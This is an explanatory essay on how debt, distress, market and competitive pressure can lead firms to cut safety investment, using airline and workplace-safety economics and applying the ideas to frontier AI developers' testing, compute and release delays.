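# How Financial Pressure on AI Developers Could Erode Safety Investment

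## What do "financial pressure" and "safety investment" mean?

Firms pay for safety out of the same money they use to repay lenders, reward shareholders and grow. When that money runs short, or when managers want it for something else, they may spend less on safety. Economists have studied for decades how this affects safety at airlines and factories. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

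Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm spends to prevent harm, including the revenue it forgoes by delaying or withholding a product. An airline whose profits have fallen might postpone an aircraft overhaul that is nearly due, if the rules allow a few more months of flying. This saves cash this year, and most likely nothing goes wrong. For an AI company whose revenue has stalled, however, delay can cost money. If its safety staff want six more weeks to test a model that is almost ready to sell, the company loses six weeks of sales by waiting. A definition that counted only maintenance bills and salaries would therefore miss much of what an AI developer can give up for safety.

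Such delays do happen. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks.

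### Four kinds of pressure

People use "financial pressure" for at least four things: distress, debt service, market pressure and competition.

A firm is in financial distress when it struggles, or may soon struggle, to pay what it owes. Its accounts show that cash is running down and that bills due within the year exceed its cash and the assets it could quickly turn into cash. Its managers focus on the next payment due, so it is hard for them to justify an overhaul that might prevent an accident in three years.

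Debt service is the interest and repayment that a firm owes on fixed dates. A firm can owe a lot without being close to default, but it has to pay lenders in good years and bad, and fund maintenance from what remains. Debt service appears in the accounts as interest expense and a schedule of repayments. Contracts other than loans can also impose fixed payments. AI developers, for example, sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent computing capacity for years ahead. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports from the company's share sale prospectus that some of its commitments require minimum payments whatever the demand. The company also warns investors there that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and speed up its debt repayments. Such purchase commitments usually appear in the notes to the accounts, outside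 the total for debt, so an ordinary debt ratio can understate the burden.

Market pressure is the push to meet the profit, growth or valuation that investors expect. Even a solvent firm with excellent accounts can face it if its results fall short of a published forecast. Anthropic's move to the stock market in November 2026 raised concern about this pressure. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

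Even a charity or a government laboratory, with no lenders or shareholders, could face competitive pressure because it fears a rival will get there first. This pressure will appear in a developer's accounts as lower prices and thinner margins if the rival has already taken customers, but it may not appear there if the rival has yet to launch anything. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a careful leading company can raise the others' standards.

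The four pressures reinforce one another. A rival's launch can take revenue, causing the firm to miss its target and lenders to ask for a higher rate, and within a year the firm is in distress. The pressures are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. New capital relieves distress but does little about a rival, and it may well fund a faster race. Economists also use the term "financing constraint" for a limit on how much money a firm can raise, or a cost of raising it so high that the firm passes up worthwhile spending. Distress and heavy debt tend to cause such a constraint, though a young firm with no debt can face one too.

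### The accounts of a small airline

An invented airline can illustrate the accounting terms. It starts the year with $100 million in assets, made up of $10 million in cash and $90 million in aircraft and equipment. It owes lenders $60 million, and the other $40 million belongs to its owners. Leverage is how much of a firm is financed by debt, usually measured as debt divided by assets, so the airline's leverage is 60 percent. The table shows the airline's finances, ignoring taxes, in an ordinary year, a year in which revenue drops by a tenth, and the same bad year with one $3 million overhaul put off.

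| $ million | Ordinary year | Bad year | Bad year, overhaul postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Operating costs paid in cash | 68 | 68 | 65 |
| Depreciation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Operating profit | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Operating margin | 7.5% | −2.8% | 1.4% |
| Interest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loan repayment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New equipment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Change in cash | 0 | −8 | −5 |

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), a study of whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, relied mainly on operating margin, which is operating profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. Rose noted that operating margin follows profit more closely than cash because it counts depreciation as a cost. Depreciation is a yearly charge for the wear on aircraft the airline bought earlier, and it lowers profit without using any cash. Cash flow is cash in minus cash out, and it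 includes payments that operating profit ignores, such as loan repayments.

In the bad year the airline spends $8 million more cash than it takes in, and this shortfall is its cash burn. At this rate, the $10 million in the bank lasts fifteen months. Leverage rises to about 62 percent even though the airline repays $4 million of debt, because its assets shrink faster than its loans.

Postponing the overhaul turns an operating loss into a small profit and makes the cash last two years instead of fifteen months, which pleases both the lenders and the shareholders. An outsider reading these figures could tell that costs had fallen, but not that an aircraft was flying with older parts.

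Losses and cash burn can also differ widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, because the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### What safety investment consists of

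Rose's list of airline safety investments includes more frequent maintenance, newer equipment, experienced staff, intensive training and aircraft with better safety technology. Inspection and compliance also belong on the list. Airlines work under detailed federal rules, but how fully they comply depends partly on the cost of compliance, the chance that an inspector notices a lapse, and the size of the penalty.

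Factories have similar needs. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) gives examples from conversations with industrial safety practitioners. Replacing steel hoisting cable with more expensive synthetic fibre reduces recoil when a cable snaps. The aluminium company Alcoa set a limit of four miles per hour for forklifts on one production floor. Under "lockout-tagout" procedures, workers shut off a faulty machine and nobody may use it until someone has repaired it properly. Even rules like these cost money, because somebody has to enforce them, training takes workers off the line, and a locked machine, like a delayed AI model, produces nothing.

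An AI developer's list looks different:

- alignment research, which tries to make models follow their users' intentions and hold to human values
- testing before release
- monitoring of what models do once they are running
- security, above all for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it
- abuse prevention, such as stopping people from using a model for cyberattacks
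- incident response
- the computing power that all of this work uses
- delay

The scarce resources are staff and computing power. Nolan reported that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during 2026, and that in November it was moving more than 100 others. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI said its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power required.

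Besides paying for electricity, a developer that uses computing power for safety research gives up other uses of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a given amount of computing power among capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and customers, so more for safety means less for one of the others. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays more powerful models, which gives safety researchers more time. Presumably, a developer short of cash would protect the computing power that serves paying customers, while one that fears a rival would protect capability research, so under either pressure safety research would be the easy one to cut.

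Safety investment has no clear boundary. For example, monitoring that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files both prevents harm and improves the product. Gan also allows for safety work that advances capability. Companies therefore have some freedom in what they label safety, and two companies' safety spending totals may cover different kinds of work.

### Why researchers count accidents instead of spending

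It is hard to tell from safety budgets whether poor firms cut safety, because most firms don't have one. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies generally do not track what they spend on workplace safety, so systematic estimates do not exist. Some spending also serves both safety and production. A good supervisor, for example, keeps production moving and stops people from taking dangerous shortcuts, but accountants do not divide the supervisor's salary between the two. A few companies have chosen to give figures. The drilling company Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7 percent of its total income. Alcoa spent $4 million on safety at a single plant in 1988, after three fatal accidents there since 1971.

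Researchers therefore study outcomes (accidents, injuries, violations of safety rules) and infer what happened to safety investment. They test whether weaker finances in one year go with more accidents in the next, without measuring the change in investment in between, which nobody can observe. This inference is unreliable because outcomes also depend on luck. An airline can neglect maintenance for years without an accident, and a careful airline can still lose an aircraft.

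Each outcome also has its own weakness. Airlines can hardly hide accidents, which by definition involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. But accidents are rare. Rose counted three per million departures in 1980–86. Incidents, which are dangerous events that fall short of accidents, were far more common, at 87 per million departures in 1981–86. But someone has to decide to report them, and a safety-conscious airline may report more than a careless one. Recorded violations depend on what inspectors look for, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm short of money may save on things that injure workers without breaking any rule.

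A little information about AI developers' safety inputs has begun to appear, but outcomes remain hard to count, and AI has no measure comparable to aviation's accidents per million departures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power between July 13 and 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers publish such figures so that outsiders can follow what happens inside the companies. It covers only one week at one company, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling.

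### Telling cause from correlation

When Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, 2026, its shares opened about 7 percent higher. Investors may have liked the caution, but Nolan also reported that rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares may have risen for that reason or another, so the correlation doesn't establish that the delay caused the rise.

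Studies of debt and injuries face the same problem on a larger scale. If firms with more debt have more injured workers, the debt may have reduced safety spending, but Cohn and Wardlaw set out several other explanations. Heavy machinery injures people and also makes good collateral, so firms that own a lot of it borrow a lot. Bad managers may both waste money and run dangerous plants. Fast-growing firms use up cash and hire inexperienced workers. The causation may also run the other way, with injuries draining the firm's money. Finally, safety spending uses up cash, which can make a conscientious firm look poor and hide a true effect.

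The ideal experiment would take two identical firms, give one of them a large sum of money at random, and compare their injuries afterwards. No one will run this experiment, so researchers approximate it. One simple precaution is to compare this year's accidents with last year's profits, because an accident this year cannot have reduced last year's profits.

Firm fixed effects go further by giving each firm its own baseline, which lets the researcher test whether the same firm has more accidents in years when it owes more. Anything constant about the firm, such as its trade or usual management style, drops out of the comparison. This can change the result. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, workplaces whose parent firms had more cash had fewer injuries, but the pattern disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself. Year effects similarly remove changes that affect every firm at once,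 such as better air traffic control. Neither method accounts for changes within a single firm, such as a new boss who borrows heavily and also doesn't value training.

To estimate how financial pressure affects safety, researchers look for a cash-flow shock, a sudden gain or loss of cash from a cause outside the firm's control. Cohn and Wardlaw used a 2004 tax holiday on profits that American companies brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Each affected some firms and not others. For example, if injuries rise from 4 to 5 per 100 workers at firms that lost cash, and from 4 to 4.4 at similar firms that did not, the second group's increase of 0.4 is probably what would have happened at the first group anyway. The estimated effect of the shock is the remaining 0.6. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.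 It works only if injury rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the shock, but they can't observe what would have happened afterward without it.

All of these methods need years of consistent records from many firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and their finances and technology change from quarter to quarter, so most of the statistical evidence has to come from older industries.

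## Why might a firm short of money cut safety?

A firm may cut safety spending because it cannot afford it. Economists have also explained why a firm that could afford it might choose not to spend the money, in which case extra cash may not help.

### When outside money costs too much

A firm short of cash may skip a safety project even if it would earn more than it costs. In a simple textbook economy, the firm would borrow or sell shares to fund the project, but Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) explained in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* why this often fails. Managers know more about their firm's prospects than outsiders do. Investors who cannot tell good firms from bad ones offer all of them an average price, so a good firm has to sell its shares for less than they are worth. Lenders may refuse some loans, because raising interest rates to cover the bad borrowers would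 drive away the good ones.

A firm avoids these costs when it spends money it has already earned. When profits fall, it has less of that money, and some projects that were worth funding from earnings are not worth funding with outside money. Managers then have to choose which projects to drop, and a training course or an overhaul is an obvious candidate.

Fazzari and colleagues tested whether investment depends on cash flow, using data on 422 American manufacturing firms from 1970 to 1984. They sorted the firms by dividends, reasoning that a growing firm that pays almost none probably needs all the cash it earns. Among the 49 firms that paid the least, investment closely tracked cash flow, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). Among the 334 that paid the most, the correlation was 0.20. The difference between the groups remained when the economists accounted for how investors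 valued each firm's prospects and for sales, which can both bring in cash and give a firm a reason to expand. They studied investment in plant and equipment, however, so applying the result to safety spending requires a further inference.

### A precaution that debt makes unprofitable

Now suppose a firm can afford a safety precaution. It has $800 million in assets, and an accident would do $1,000 million of harm and wipe it out. Spending $20 million would cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. Expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, would fall from $50 million to $20 million, so the precaution would prevent $30 million of expected harm for $20 million.

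If the firm has no debt, its shareholders own everything that remains. If it spends the money on safety, they have a 98 percent chance of keeping $780 million, which is worth $764.4 million on average. If it doesn't, they have a 95 percent chance of keeping $800 million, which is worth $760 million on average. The firm therefore spends the money, because doing so leaves its shareholders $4.4 million better off on average.

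Suppose instead that the firm owes lenders $500 million. Shareholders keep only what is left after repayment. With the spending, they have a 98 percent chance of $280 million, worth $274.4 million. Without it, they have a 95 percent chance of $300 million, worth $285 million. The precaution would cost them $10.6 million, so a firm run for its shareholders skips it, although the danger to everyone else is the same as before.

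| Debt ($ million) | Shareholders' expected value with the spending | Without the spending | Does the firm spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 764.4 | 760.0 | Yes |
| 100 | 666.4 | 665.0 | Yes |
| 200 | 568.4 | 570.0 | No |
| 500 | 274.4 | 285.0 | No |

Shareholders would reject the precaution if the firm's debt were above about $147 million. The precaution costs them about $20 million and raises their chance of keeping their stake by three percentage points, so it benefits them only if that stake is worth more than roughly $653 million. With $500 million of debt, they would still approve the precaution if it cost less than about $9.2 million.

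Even the firm without debt might refuse the precaution if it had no cash on hand. Its shareholders gain only about $4.5 million from the precaution after paying its $20 million cost, so they would give it up if raising the money cost them more than that in fees and underpriced shares. That would be a financing constraint, which doesn't explain why the firm with $500 million of debt refuses even with $20 million in the bank.

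### Debt overhang

If an accident would leave the lenders with nothing, the precaution raises their expected repayment by $15 million, from $475 million to $490 million, but the shareholders would pay for it.

Economists call this problem debt overhang. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) describes a firm deciding whether to invest in a project. Without debt, shareholders invest whenever the project is worth more than it costs. If the firm has debt, the project has to be worth more than its cost plus the amount owed, because lenders are paid first. For example, if a firm owes $40 million, its shareholders will not put in $20 million to create something worth $50 million, since they would get back only $10 million.

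Myers counted maintenance, recruitment and employee training, as well as new factories, as investments that a firm may or may not make, depending on how much it owes its creditors.

Lenders would find it hard to solve the problem by offering a deal. In the example, they could forgive $11 million of debt on condition that the firm takes the precaution. Shareholders would be very slightly better off than if they did nothing, and the lenders would expect about $479 million instead of $475 million. But many separate lenders would have to agree, and they would have to check that the firm did the work. Myers doubted that contracts could ensure this. He wrote that no sane lawyer would draft a contract requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". Managers estimate what a project is worth, and they can give a pessimistic estimate if they don't want to invest.

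In his model, the problem disappears if the debt falls due before the firm has to decide whether to invest. Either the shareholders repay it or the lenders take over, and whoever then owns the firm gets the full benefit of investing. But an early repayment date creates other problems for a firm that is already short of cash.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

Debt can also give owners a reason to take risks. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the owner has invested $10,000. The owner would have a strong incentive to gamble on a huge payoff with little chance of success, because the lenders would bear most of the loss. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a very small stake of their own.

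Suppose a chemical plant owes $80 million. If its owners run it normally and stop it for inspections, it will certainly be worth $100 million. If they run it flat out and skip the inspections, it has an even chance of being worth $150 million or, after a breakdown, $30 million. The gamble leaves the plant worth $90 million on average, $10 million less than running it normally. Yet it raises the owners' expected share from $20 million to $35 million, because the lenders' expected repayment falls from $80 million to $55 million. Economists call this risk shifting.

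Under debt overhang, owners turn down a precaution because the benefit would go to creditors. Owners who shift risk want the dangerous plan for its profits, so they will be most eager to drop whatever delays it, such as a shutdown for inspection or a long series of tests before a launch.

Lenders can foresee this, so they charge more at the start or write conditions into the loan that limit dividends and new borrowing or require a minimum amount of working capital. An owner who wants a cheap loan therefore has a reason to accept supervision. But Jensen and Meckling thought that conditions detailed enough to protect lenders completely would almost put the lenders in charge of the firm. The danger is probably greatest when a firm gets into financial trouble after it has borrowed, because the interest rate may already be fixed and the owners have much less to lose than before.

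### Harm larger than the firm

Even a firm with no debt can neglect safety. If the firm in the worked example had $600 million in assets and no debt, its shareholders would expect to have $568.4 million with the precaution and $570 million without it. They would decline the precaution because they can lose at most $600 million, while an accident would do $1,000 million of harm.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the classic paper on this problem. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety at the plant, and perhaps it should not have built it at all.

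In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the harm. If the firm is liable for every accident it causes, has assets of only y, and cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

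Debt makes this worse, and the order in which creditors get paid determines who bears the loss. In the version of the example with $500 million of debt, if the accident's victims have first claim on the firm's assets, the lenders lose everything in an accident, so they at least have a reason to ask about safety. If the lenders have first claim, they get their $500 million back whatever happens and the victims get nothing. The shareholders refuse the precaution in both cases, but in the second the lenders have no reason to object.

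Shavell found that some firms with assets smaller than the harm they might do will take full care under a negligence rule when they would not otherwise. A firm that has taken proper care pays nothing under this rule, so care can remove its liability completely instead of just making liability less likely. However, courts have to be able to tell what proper care was, which could be difficult with a new technology.

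Insurance is an obvious remedy, but firms with few assets, which need it most, have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. An insurer can check fairly easily that a utility has installed a safety device. It is much harder to check how well the utility trains its operators, and a fully insured utility has less reason to train them well.

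### Reputation loses value when the firm may not survive

Customers can punish a careless firm by leaving. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, buyers cannot check a product's quality beforehand, but if the firm cheats, they all find out and never buy that product from it again. The firm compares a single gain from cheating with all the future profits it would lose.

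Even customers this well informed may not keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm earns no extra profit from staying honest, so it cheats. To prevent this, customers have to pay a premium large enough that the firm's future profits from honesty outweigh the gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5 percent, they do as long as that gain is less than 21 times the firm's yearly profit from honesty.

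Klein and Leffler's calculation assumes that an honest firm can last forever. Suppose instead that after the first year it has a one-in-five chance of failing each year. The limit then falls from 21 times its yearly profit to about four. Customers would punish the firm as harshly as before, but it may fail before it loses their business. Savage's version of the argument, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, is that an airline close to bankruptcy can save on prevention now and use bankruptcy to escape the cost of crashes later. He also offered a kinder explanation, that the airline cuts costs in the hope of surviving until business improves.

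Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, found that debt makes a firm's promise of high quality less believable in some situations, but may make it more believable if the firm's assets would sell for a lot in a liquidation. This is probably because the owners could otherwise cheat their customers, close the business and keep the proceeds of the sale. If lenders have first claim on those proceeds, the owners gain less by closing.

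### Cuts that investors cannot see

Solvent firms may cut safety too. In a 1989 model, the economist Jeremy Stein showed how managers who care about the current share price can sacrifice long-term value, even when investors understand what the managers are doing.

Suppose investors value a firm at ten times its yearly profit. A manager who cancels $5 million of safety training adds $5 million to profit and, if nobody notices, $50 million to the firm's market value. Investors know that managers do this, so they discount every firm's reported profits somewhat. A manager who keeps the training faces the same discount and reports a lower profit. So managers all make the cut, their firms become less safe, and share prices are no higher than if nobody had made it.

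The small airline's postponed overhaul was a cut of this kind. Savage wrote that an airline might want a quick financial boost to raise its share price, attract a buyer, or prove to shareholders that a merger has produced the promised savings. Extra cash would help little in these cases, because the manager was never short of it.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Some economists expect debt to make firms better run. Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, for example on acquisitions that only make the firm bigger, and that debt forces them to pay it to lenders instead. If he was right, an indebted firm might cut corporate jets and weak acquisitions long before maintenance. It might even look after its machines better, since a breakdown could make it miss a payment.

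Some safety spending may be wasteful. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, considered the possibility that American airlines had too many maintenance bases and mechanics before the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. They argued that cutting the excess could make society better off overall, even if accidents rose somewhat. But a firm may need spare capacity in a bad year even if it looks wasteful in an ordinary one, and managers under pressure to repay lenders may cut it without checking.

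Managers may also be more cautious than their shareholders, because a manager loses a job when the firm goes bankrupt, while an investor with shares in a hundred firms loses only a small part of the portfolio. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) showed that managers who want to build a good reputation favour relatively safe projects, which serves lenders' interests even though shareholders hire and fire the managers. Firms can also have reputations to protect. Diamond found in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* that borrowers with an established good reputation among lenders have less reason to take excessive risks, though this may not restrain a borrower with a short credit history.

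This is a serious objection to the risk-shifting theory, which assumes that managers do what is best for shareholders. But it is less reassuring about maintenance, because a manager who cancels an overhaul to avoid bankruptcy this year may have left before any accident happens.

Safety can also pay for itself. Savage described an airline's expected safety cost as what it spends on prevention plus the probability of a crash multiplied by the damage the airline would suffer. An airline that does almost nothing to prevent crashes can lower this total by spending more on prevention, until the next dollar saves only a dollar of expected damage. A sensible airline would provide at least that much safety, however poor it was.

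Everyday savings strengthen the argument, since a well-kept machine stops less often as well as injuring fewer people. If the $20 million precaution in the worked example also prevented $11 million of stoppages, even the firm with $500 million of debt would take it. But Savage's calculation includes only the damage that the airline itself bears. A firm that can avoid paying part of the damages through bankruptcy will choose less safety, and the savings must arrive soon enough to help a firm that is running out of cash.

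Finally, outsiders can make it expensive for a firm to neglect safety. Rose noted that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and penalise it for spending too little. A safer airline may charge higher fares and pay lower wages and insurance premiums. These penalties work only if outsiders can see what the airline is doing, and Rose pointed out that the airline may know much more about its safety than they do.

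In practice the penalties seem fairly weak. Savage cited a study of American data from 1960 to 1985 in which airlines lost only about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand after a crash. In Taiwan, airlines lost about 22 percent of monthly demand for two and a half months on average. Passengers do sometimes abandon an airline with a notorious record, and a few such airlines have had to shrink or close. But passengers can hardly rank ordinary airlines by safety, since crashes are rare and often have strange causes. Insurers might do better, but Moses and Savage observed that they usually base premiums on the whole industry's record instead of the individual airline's. The two economists concluded that governments need to inspect airlines as well.

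### What each theory predicts

Several of these explanations can apply to the same firm. They lead to different predictions about which firms will cut safety, which precautions they will cut first, and how much extra cash would help.

| Theory | Who cuts safety? | What goes first? | Would more cash help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing constraints | Firms with little cash and poor access to outside money | Anything they can postpone, even if it would pay for itself | Yes, directly |
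| Debt overhang | Firms that may not repay their lenders in full | Maintenance and training that would mostly benefit lenders | Yes, if it pays down debt, but shareholders will not want to supply it |
| Risk shifting | Indebted firms whose owners have little left to lose | Checks that slow down a risky but lucrative plan | Only if it gives the owners more to lose |
| Judgment-proof problem | Firms with assets smaller than the harm they could do, with or without debt | Protection against rare, very large accidents | Only if the amount is large and victims can claim it |
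| Reputation | Firms that may soon fail or that earn thin margins | Quality that customers discover late | Yes, if it makes survival likelier |
| Cuts investors cannot see | Firms whose managers need a higher share price soon, including solvent firms | Work that outsiders cannot observe | Very little |
| Debt as discipline | Firms with cash to waste neglect safety more than indebted ones | Wasteful projects, before safety | No, it may encourage waste |
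| Cautious managers | Few firms, while managers have jobs and reputations to protect | Risky projects, before safety | Very little |
| Safety that pays for itself | No firm cuts below the level that saves it money | Only precautions that cost the firm more than they save | Only if the firm cannot afford the initial cost |
| Punishment by customers and insurers | Firms whose carelessness outsiders cannot detect | Precautions that nobody outside can check | Very little, while better information would help |

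## Do airlines have more accidents when they earn less?

Airlines are useful for testing theories about money and safety because American records of both profits and accidents go back to the 1950s. Those records suggest that smaller airlines have somewhat more accidents after a financially bad year. The evidence for the largest airlines is weaker and partly contradictory.

### The worry after deregulation

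When the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, critics expected competition to make flying more dangerous. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes a typical critic, Thayer, who wrote that competition forces companies to "cheat and cut corners in ways that are dangerous to their customers".

Accidents kept getting rarer, however. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that large American airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per flight in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The economists Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that the rate of accidents that started with equipment failures fell by 71 percent, whereas skimping on maintenance should have raised it. Kennet (1990) followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely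 to shut down.

These figures are reassuring about the industry as a whole, but they don't show whether an airline that loses money becomes more dangerous. Better radar and aircraft could have made every airline safer while the unprofitable ones improved less than the others. To find out, researchers have to compare individual airlines.

In 1986, Devra Golbe compared profits and accident counts at 11 of the largest domestic airlines, first for 1963–66 and then for 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An airline's accident count can vary a lot from year to year by chance alone. In a larger sample that Rose collected later, airlines averaged 1.35 accidents a year, most of them not fatal. If accidents strike at random at that rate, an airline will have none in about one year out of four and three or more in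 about one year out of six, even if its safety never changes. With so few airlines and years, Golbe could easily have missed a real effect.

### Thirty years of accidents at 35 airlines

For *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose gathered data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, which together had nearly 1,000 accidents. She assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that strike independently of one another, and that the number to expect at an airline in a given year is

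expected accidents = D × exp(Xβ)

D is the airline's departures that year, in thousands. Xβ is a weighted sum of facts about the airline: its operating margin the year before, the average length of its flights, the total miles it had flown, the share of its flights that were international, and whether it was based in Alaska, where flying was much more dangerous. The sum also includes a term for each calendar year. The exponential function, exp, keeps the accident rate above zero and means that a change in any of these facts raises or lowers the rate by a percentage.

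The weight on operating margin was −0.969, so one extra percentage point of margin goes with about 1 percent fewer accidents the next year. A typical difference in margin within the sample (one standard deviation) was 7.6 points, which corresponds to 7.4 percent fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076 ≈ 0.074). An airline that would otherwise have 3.42 accidents per million departures would have 3.17. The invented small airline's margin fell from 7.5 percent to −2.8 percent in its bad year, and the same formula gives about 10 percent more accidents the next year.

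The estimate is not very precise. Its standard error, a measure of how much it could easily vary by chance, is 0.537. The estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and economists usually want about two before they rule out chance. The plausible effect of a 7.6-point gain therefore ranges from about 14 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was about three times as large, but even less precise because fatal accidents are so rare.

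William Evans found almost the same effect on total accidents in a sample of about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987. But he compared accidents with profits in the same year, so part of the link he found could exist because accidents reduce profits.

Rose used firm fixed effects to compare each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, so that the results wouldn't simply reflect some airlines having consistently better managers. The estimated effect of profits on accidents became larger and more precise. This is the best evidence in her study that low profits cause accidents, although a problem such as a badly handled merger could still reduce an airline's profits and disrupt its crews at the same time.

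The study also doesn't show what airlines did differently in their bad years, because Rose had no good measure of safety investment. Maintenance spending can be a misleading measure. In her 1987 paper, Rose divided 31 airlines into high and low spenders on maintenance per mile. In five of the six periods she examined, the low spenders had clearly lower accident rates, half to two-thirds those of the high spenders. She suspected that international airlines explained part of this, since they spent heavily and had more accidents than average. Older aircraft could have the same effect, because they need more repairs and may still be less safe.

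### Small airlines and large ones

Rose then let the effect of profit vary with airline size. The table shows the percentage change in accidents or reported incidents associated with a one-point increase in operating margin. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Average departures a year | Accidents, comparing all airlines | Accidents, comparing each airline with itself | Reported incidents, comparing each airline with itself |
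|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 (15 airlines) | −2.3 (1.9) | −2.8 (0.9) | −4.2 (0.5) |
| 75,000 to 225,000 (14 airlines) | −0.9 (0.8) | −1.8 (0.6) | −2.7 (0.2) |
| Over 225,000 (6 airlines) | 0.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (0.6) | +0.7 (0.1) |

Small airlines had fewer accidents after more profitable years, and the effect is clear when each airline is compared with itself in other years. At 2.8 percent per point, the hypothetical airline's bad year would go with about a third more accidents, instead of a tenth more. For the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United, the estimated link between profits and accidents is so close to zero that it could be chance.

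Using incident data from 26 airlines in 1981–86, Rose found that the link between profit and reported incidents depended on an airline's size. At small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, depending on which other financial measures she included. At the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profit. In the accident data, she could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes.

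But airlines report many of these incidents themselves, and they evidently leave some out. In the accident data, international flights were about 35 percent riskier than domestic ones. Yet airlines reported only 1 to 5 percent as many incidents on international flights as Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights. She thought part of the gap probably came from airlines not reporting incidents abroad, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, was less likely to find out.

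If struggling airlines report less, the true effect at small airlines is larger than the table shows. Such underreporting could also explain the odd result for large airlines, which may simply report more in good years.

Small airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) reported more incidents, which Rose found difficult to interpret. The result counts against the simplest explanation, that a cash shortage directly leads small airlines to skimp on safety, because those with more working capital should then have had fewer incidents.

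She suggested several reasons why large airlines might respond less to a bad year. They can borrow more easily or draw on bigger reserves. They fly so often that outsiders can learn something about their safety from their accident record, whereas a small airline's record is mostly luck. The FAA may also watch them more closely. Any of these would help explain why Golbe, who studied only large airlines, found no link between earnings and accidents.

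On December 19, 2005, a seaplane operated by Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small airline, lost its right wing shortly after takeoff from Miami, and all 20 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline for failing to find and properly repair cracks in the wing, and the FAA for failing to notice. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a report for the NTSB that followed the crash, describes earlier warnings: Chalk's had cancelled scheduled flights several times for maintenance, and its finances and staff turnover should have prompted closer inspection. But one crash can't show whether Chalk's would have repaired the wing properly with more money.

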